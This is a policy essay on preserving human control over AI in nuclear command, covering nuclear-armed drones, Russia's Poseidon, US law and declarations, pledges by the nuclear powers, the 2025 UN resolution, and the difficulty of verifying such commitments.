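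Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that governments announce in advance that they would penalize any state that built an automated launch system, for example with sanctions. They also suggest that NATO use wargames to prepare its response to an automated threat. They still advise NATO countries against building such systems themselves, because of the danger of malfunction, hacking and escalation.

### Drones that can come back

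Nuclear weapons have long traveled on uncrewed vehicles, since every ballistic missile is one. Depp and Scharre see a fundamental difference between a missile and a recoverable drone. Launching a nuclear missile is a decision to carry out a strike, whereas operators can send a nuclear-armed drone on patrol and still call it back. A government might do this to warn an opponent, or to have a weapon nearby in case it later decided to attack. During the patrol, the government would depend on the drone's communications and onboard software.

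Operators can lose control of drones. In 2011, American operators lost contact with an RQ-170, a secret stealth drone, over Afghanistan, and Iran ended up with it. In 2017, a small Army drone flew more than 600 miles from southern Arizona to Denver after its operators lost communications. We can't infer from these incidents how often a nuclear-armed drone would go astray, since it would presumably have better links and stricter safeguards. But a government would be most likely to send one out as a signal during a crisis, when an opponent would have the most reason to jam its communications. The opponent might also be unable to tell a lost drone from an attacking one.

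Nuclear-armed drones have some military appeal. A drone already in the air is safe from an attack on its runway, and it has no crew to get tired. A government that feared losing its bombers on the ground might think the drones were worth the risk.

Depp and Scharre expected the B-21, a new nuclear-capable US bomber, to be able to fly uncrewed missions in the future, which raises the question of whether it should carry nuclear weapons without a crew. They report that General Robin Rand, then the head of Air Force Global Strike Command, said in 2016 that it would always have a crew when it carried them. But in the words they quote, Rand said only that, if pressed, he liked having a pilot in the loop, particularly because the aircraft would have a nuclear as well as a conventional role. A general's preference does not bind his successors, which supports their argument for an official policy.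 The same question applies to the large uncrewed undersea vehicles that the United States was also developing, which could carry weapons.

### Would the rule cover Poseidon?

Poseidon is a Russian nuclear-powered undersea vehicle with a nuclear warhead. O'Brien calls it a torpedo, while Depp and Scharre call it an autonomous vehicle and say Russia reportedly intends it for a second or third strike against the United States. A rule about recoverable platforms would apply if Russia sent it on patrol and could bring it back, but not if Russia fired it at a port with no means of recalling it, because the launch would then be the decision to strike. Depp and Scharre consider a patrol possible in principle but say Russia's plans are unclear.

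The distinction works less well for a weapon this slow. ДВ-РОСС's *Атомная подводная лодка «Хабаровск», являющаяся носителем торпед «Посейдон», вышла в море* (2026), a report on a Russian regional news site, gives the Poseidon's range as up to 10,000 kilometers. At an assumed speed of 100 kilometers per hour, the full trip would take more than four days. The war might end before the weapon arrived, and the operators could stop it only if they could communicate with it underwater. A one-way vehicle could also wait near a harbor for an order to attack, and would then be as dangerous as a recoverable drone.

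Governments could deal with the second problem by promising not to send out a nuclear weapon on an uncrewed vehicle until a person has decided to carry out a strike. This would forbid patrols, whether or not the vehicle could return, but still allow ordinary missiles. Russia could also still fire Poseidon in retaliation, so the weapon's long journey would remain a danger unless the rule also required a way to stop it.

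Russia has continued to develop it. Putin announced a successful test in the autumn of 2025, according to ДВ-РОСС. In August 2026, the Khabarovsk, a submarine designed to carry the weapon, was undergoing sea trials in the White Sea, Nilsen (2026) reported in *Russia's doomsday submarine sets sail for the first time*. The submarine can reportedly carry up to six of the torpedoes, though Western analysts think Russia probably exaggerates what the torpedoes can do, according to Noviny.sk's *Rusko testuje ponorku Chabarovsk. Na palube má niesť šesť jadrových torpéd* (2026).

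An American promise to forgo nuclear-armed drones is unlikely to persuade Russia to give up Poseidon. O'Brien points out that Putin has openly presented his new weapons as a way to get past American missile defenses, which the promise would leave in place. It is more likely to influence countries that have not yet built such weapons. Depp and Scharre want Washington to explain the dangers publicly, as it did when it renounced antisatellite weapons that scatter debris, in the hope that other nuclear powers will decide against nuclear-armed drones before investing in them.

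## Securing human control in law and between states

An American example may not be enough to restrain other nuclear powers. Depp and Scharre warn that without formal agreements, states risk a "creeping automation" that could gradually undermine nuclear stability. A government might first add software that sorts sensor data and later let it assess warnings of an attack, without ever deciding to give a machine a role in decisions about nuclear war.

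The danger may change over time. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, divides the adoption of a new technology into three stages. At first, people think it works better than it does, so they rely on it too much and miss its errors. After some disappointments or accidents, they trust it less than they should. With enough experience, they come to expect what it can actually do. Horowitz's example of the second stage is the American Civil War, when Union generals preferred familiar muzzle-loading guns even though breech-loading and repeating rifles were already mature.

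For nuclear weapons, he considers the first stage the most dangerous. Armed forces might depend on warning software that is not ready, or take risks in a crisis because they overrate their AI surveillance. In the second stage, they might ignore software that could have exposed a false alarm.

Horowitz says there is too little evidence for a strong empirical claim, and his model is only conceptual. It also fits nuclear warning imperfectly, because the third stage requires experience. Operators can learn how often a system raises false alarms, but they have no real attacks to learn from about how well it detects one, so their trust in it could stay miscalibrated for decades.

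Automation is not inevitable, however. Horowitz points out that leaders want to control any use of nuclear weapons and that armed forces want systems that work. He expects states confident they can retaliate to take fewer risks with AI, and thinks North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, would be more tempted.

A rule adopted early could restrain a government while its confidence in AI is least reliable. Declared policy is the easiest rule to adopt, but a new president can drop it without anyone's approval. A statute lasts until Congress changes it, though it binds only the United States. An international pledge can include the other nuclear powers, but their pledges on AI have so far been nonbinding. A government that abandoned one would lose little except trust.

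### American policy since 2022

In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, the former official Chris McGuire recalls suggesting at the White House in mid-2021 that the United States promise to keep a human in the loop, after a national commission on AI had recommended such a statement. Defense officials found the idea odd. He thinks it got into the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review almost because they had "bigger fish to fry".

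President Trump's administration repeated the promise in a May 2026 report for a conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), according to the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. The new version covers "informing and executing" the president's decisions to begin or end nuclear use, but it omits the earlier reference to "all actions critical to" those tasks.

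The change could broaden the promise, since the Pentagon can no longer exempt an action by calling it not critical. It could also weaken the promise, because having one person somewhere in the process might be enough to satisfy it. The Arms Control Association treats the new sentence as a reaffirmation, and nothing suggests that the administration meant to change the policy.

The promise to keep a human in the loop may soon be missing from current formal policy documents. According to the Arms Control Association's *Addressing the Growing Threats Posed by AI in Nuclear Operations* (2026), the Pentagon is conducting a "nuclear strategy review" instead of a new Nuclear Posture Review. If the resulting strategy omitted the promise, officials might reasonably wonder whether the policy still applied, even though nobody had revoked it.

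McGuire's position shows how far a later administration could narrow the American commitment. He wants AI throughout the warning and communications systems, and insists only that a human make the first decision to use nuclear weapons. After that, he says, AI would probably make many decisions, possibly including some about further nuclear use. The commitment covers ending a nuclear war as well as starting one, so it should apply to those later decisions too.

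### What Congress has done

Depp and Scharre cite a precedent from the 1980s for writing human control into law. While the United States was developing the Strategic Defense Initiative, a planned shield against ballistic missiles, Congress required an "affirmative human decision" by someone with "an appropriate level of authority" before such defenses could be used.

This is a useful precedent because the case for automation is stronger in missile defense than in nuclear retaliation. An interceptor must hit a missile in flight, while a country with secure forces can wait before it retaliates. If Congress could require a human decision for missile defense, it is hard to see why it could not require one for retaliation. But the wording would need to be tighter, because an "appropriate level of authority" lets the military choose who decides, whereas only the president can order a nuclear strike.

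In April 2023, Senator Edward Markey and three members of the House, one of them a Republican, introduced the Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have denied funding to any system that launches nuclear weapons without "meaningful human control". The sponsors wanted to turn existing Pentagon policy into law, according to *U.S. Wants China to Pledge It Won't Let AI Control Nuclear Weapons*. A funding ban is effective in practice because the Pentagon cannot legally build a system with money Congress has withheld.

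Congress later adopted a weaker provision in the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual law that sets defense policy. Section 1638 of the FY2025 NDAA begins with a "sense of Congress", an opinion without legal force. In it, Congress welcomes AI for securing communications and early warning, making planning more efficient and modeling how weapons work, and urges particular care. Congress then states as policy that the use of AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards", including the principle of "positive human actions" in carrying out the president's decisions on nuclear use.

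The section contains no prohibitions, so it does not stop the Pentagon from building or buying any system. It also does not withhold money, require a report or set a penalty. Its reference to human action covers only the execution of a decision. An AI system could write the assessment and recommend the strike without violating the principle, as long as people carried out the order. The section does at least commit Congress to the principle, and a later administration cannot repeal it alone.

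A real prohibition came closer on June 10, 2026, when the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the 2027 NDAA, which would forbid the use of AI or autonomy for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the text largely follows a bill by two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and that the committee's Republican majority accepted it. The draft's wider rules on autonomous weapons would also require human supervision, a way to stop the system, and a record of how it chose its targets.

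The nuclear ban would rule out a system that launches on its own, but it would not stop AI from choosing targets. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed to forbid that in a separate bill eight days earlier. The ban might also allow an American copy of Perimeter, because an officer would still make the final decision. Lawmakers could close this gap by forbidding machines to transfer launch authority.

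In late October 2026 the nuclear ban was still only a proposal, and it could change or be dropped before the House and Senate agreed on a text. By mid-October the full House had passed its version of the NDAA, but the Senate's version had passed only in committee, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). A week later, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026), the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress to limit military AI in the final act.

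### What the nuclear powers have promised

Britain promised in June 2022 to maintain "human political control" of its nuclear weapons at all times. Two months later, in a joint paper for that year's NPT conference, the United States, Britain and France committed to human control and involvement in all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions on nuclear use. The wording is almost the same as the American review's.

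The United States had trouble getting other countries to make that commitment. Gizmodo's *The U.S. released a vague, toothless 12-point political declaration on military AI* noted that an early version of the US Political Declaration on military AI, from February 2023, included human control of nuclear weapons. The State Department later cut that passage. More than 40 countries had joined the United States in endorsing the declaration by that November, and Horowitz now counts sixty endorsements, but endorsing it did not commit them to anything on nuclear command.

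In May 2024, State Department official Paul Dean publicly asked China and Russia to match the three Western pledges, according to OODA Loop's *US Official Urges China, Russia to declare only humans, not AI, control nuclear weapons* (2024). China did so in part that November, when Xi and Biden met and affirmed the need for human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons". Their statement does not mention the warnings and advice that inform the decision.

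Pranay Vaddi, who worked on arms control at the White House, told ChinaTalk that the American side had sought this sentence for a couple of years. He considered it a success that both governments published the same words, though he would not call it an agreement. McGuire added that China rarely says anything about nuclear policy.

Russia has never joined the Western pledge, but it now has its own statement. In its report for the 2026 NPT conference, it said it ensures that "human involvement and judgment play a decisive role" in nuclear weapons, under strict oversight by the country's highest leaders. The statement describes what Russia says it already does. It is hard to know what this would exclude, since Moscow could say the same of Perimeter, citing the officer in the bunker and the leaders who switch the system on.

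The Arms Control Association's collection of official statements shows how much the promises differ:

| State | Promise or statement | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2026 | A human in the loop in all cases | Informing and executing the president's decisions to begin or end nuclear use |
| Britain, 2022 | Human political control at all times | Its nuclear weapons; jointly with the US and France, all critical actions |
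| France, 2022 | Human control and involvement | All critical actions |
| China, 2024 | Human control | The decision to use nuclear weapons |
| Russia, 2026 | A decisive role for human judgment | "The field of nuclear weapons" |
| India, 2026 | Human control | Decisions regarding nuclear weapons |
| Pakistan, after 2024 | Support for "meaningful human control" by all nuclear powers | Decisions on nuclear use |

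Pakistan, the United States, Britain and France also endorsed the longer formula about critical actions at a 2024 summit on military AI in South Korea. At the next summit in the series, in Spain in February 2026, 35 countries signed the declaration but the United States and China declined, according to RealClearWire's *The Summit Trump Should Schedule After Beijing* (2026).

### The United Nations resolution

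On December 1, 2025, the UN General Assembly made its first attempt to deal with AI in nuclear command, passing *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The resolution demands human control and oversight of nuclear command systems that use AI until states have eliminated nuclear weapons.

The United Nations lists nine opponents: the United States, Britain, France, Russia, Israel, North Korea, Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. China abstained. Three of the nine had jointly promised human control before voting against a demand for it.

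The vote does not necessarily mean that these governments want to automate nuclear decisions. They could support human control and still object to the resolution because it asks for control over whole command and communications systems, which is more than any of them had promised, or because it presents this as a temporary measure on the way to disarmament.

The United States gave a broader reason for opposing a companion resolution on military AI. Its delegation feared the resolution would be a first step toward a "global governance regime" with centralized control over the technology. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* describes the American vote on nuclear command as consistent with that position.

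Russia also objects to the language of international rules. In comments on military AI after an earlier UN resolution, it accepted human control as an important constraint but opposed putting phrases such as "meaningful human control" into agreements, because international law does not clearly define them. This may be an excuse for avoiding limits, but critics of the existing pledges make the same complaint about definitions.

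General Assembly resolutions cannot compel the nuclear powers to do anything, but RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, sees this one as a platform for further talks on the human role in nuclear command. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from the Indian think tank ORF, is more cautious. It describes a move toward lower risk, but says that rivalry, uneven commitments and the divide between nuclear and non-nuclear states still limit it.

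### Washington and Beijing in 2026

Talks between the United States and China offered another way to secure human control. Before Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, CNAS (2026) urged him to reaffirm human control and move the discussion of AI in nuclear operations to working-level experts. At the summit, the two presidents agreed to build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". The phrase came from Beijing and, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China*, refers as much to politics and economics as to the military balance.

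The two governments took more practical steps in September, when Xi visited Washington. They agreed to create a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). These links could help if one side's software misread the other's actions, but they do not limit what the software is allowed to do.

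Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". He also said that AI should not be autonomous in major military actions. AsiaOne reported both statements in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

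This would go further than the 2024 statement by including conventional war. Bessent did not mention nuclear weapons, but a nuclear strike is plainly a major military operation, so the promise should cover that too. However, human involvement is a lower standard than human control, and one government's oral summary is weaker evidence of an agreement than a sentence both have published. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) quotes no such promise in its passage on AI. It reports Xi's more general call for the two countries to guard against AI's security risks and keep AI under human control.

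The major nuclear powers had also not begun to turn their principle into rules. In July 2026, the Arms Control Association found no active discussions among them on how to apply or enforce it. In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, the association's director, Kimball (2026), blamed the Trump administration for failing to engage constructively with China or Russia on nuclear weapons after New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, expired in February. He was writing before the September summit, but the new channel from that summit addresses only a small part of his criticism.

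### Can anyone check a promise of human control?

Kimball calls the human-in-the-loop principle necessary but insufficient, because states have no agreed definitions, rules or ways to hold one another to account. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (2025) finds that even the basic terms lack a shared meaning. A human in the loop must approve the machine's actions, while a human "on the loop" can stop the machine but does not have to approve what it does.

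Whether an officer must approve a launch or can only veto it could determine whether a war starts. Suppose software sends a launch order unless an officer cancels it within two minutes. A government might call the officer's veto human control, but the missiles would launch if he hesitated or fell ill. A shared definition of human control could rule this out.

Definitions would not solve the problem of verification, which Lin also raises in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*. Satellites can photograph missile silos, but they cannot show how a command center uses its software. Inspectors inside the building might not be able to tell whether officers were making decisions or merely approving the software's output. After the inspectors left, a software update could also change which decisions the officers made themselves. Few governments would let inspectors in anyway, since, as Vaddi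 says, countries closely guard the secret of how their militaries use AI.

Kimball proposes that nuclear-armed states make a formal, ideally binding, commitment to human control, and that their military officials report regularly on the AI tools they use in nuclear operations. Independent auditors would check their practices. He also wants technical talks on automatic "firebreaks", which would block AI-enabled actions that could lead to nuclear escalation.

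Regular reports are the most realistic of these measures, although a government could leave out whatever it wanted to hide. Independent audits would be much more informative but would require access to some of a state's most secret systems. Kimball also proposes that states move away from plans for prompt retaliation, which would avoid much of this difficulty. Their leaders would then have more time to decide, and so less reason to automate.

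A commentary in War on the Rocks points out that even perfectly verifying a human's presence would not stop errors from spreading unnoticed between systems. SIPRI's *Advancing Governance at the Nexus* (2025) therefore suggests that states discuss how much human control they require and set clear red lines.

A declaration may be useful even if nobody can verify compliance. States can keep a promise that serves their own interests without fully trusting one another, and Horowitz argues that the United States and China both want to avoid an inadvertent war. A public commitment also gives officers and officials a reason to question a new system before their government adopts it. Participants in a discussion reported by the American Academy of Arts and Sciences (2026) concluded that nonbinding agreements can reduce risks, encourage dialogue and build trust.

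Horowitz suggests building on such declarations with an agreement on incidents involving autonomous military systems. It would be modeled on the Cold War Incidents at Sea Agreement between the American and Soviet navies, and would give governments a forum for sharing information about the systems they deploy. They could discuss a dangerous encounter without revealing their code. The channel that Washington and Beijing agreed to create in September might be a place to start, if it were extended to military systems.

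A government is less likely to keep humans in control out of self-interest if it fears losing its weapons in a first strike or hopes to frighten an opponent by automating its response. Horowitz considers North Korea a likely candidate for risky automation, and it is not on the Arms Control Association's list of states that have endorsed human control.
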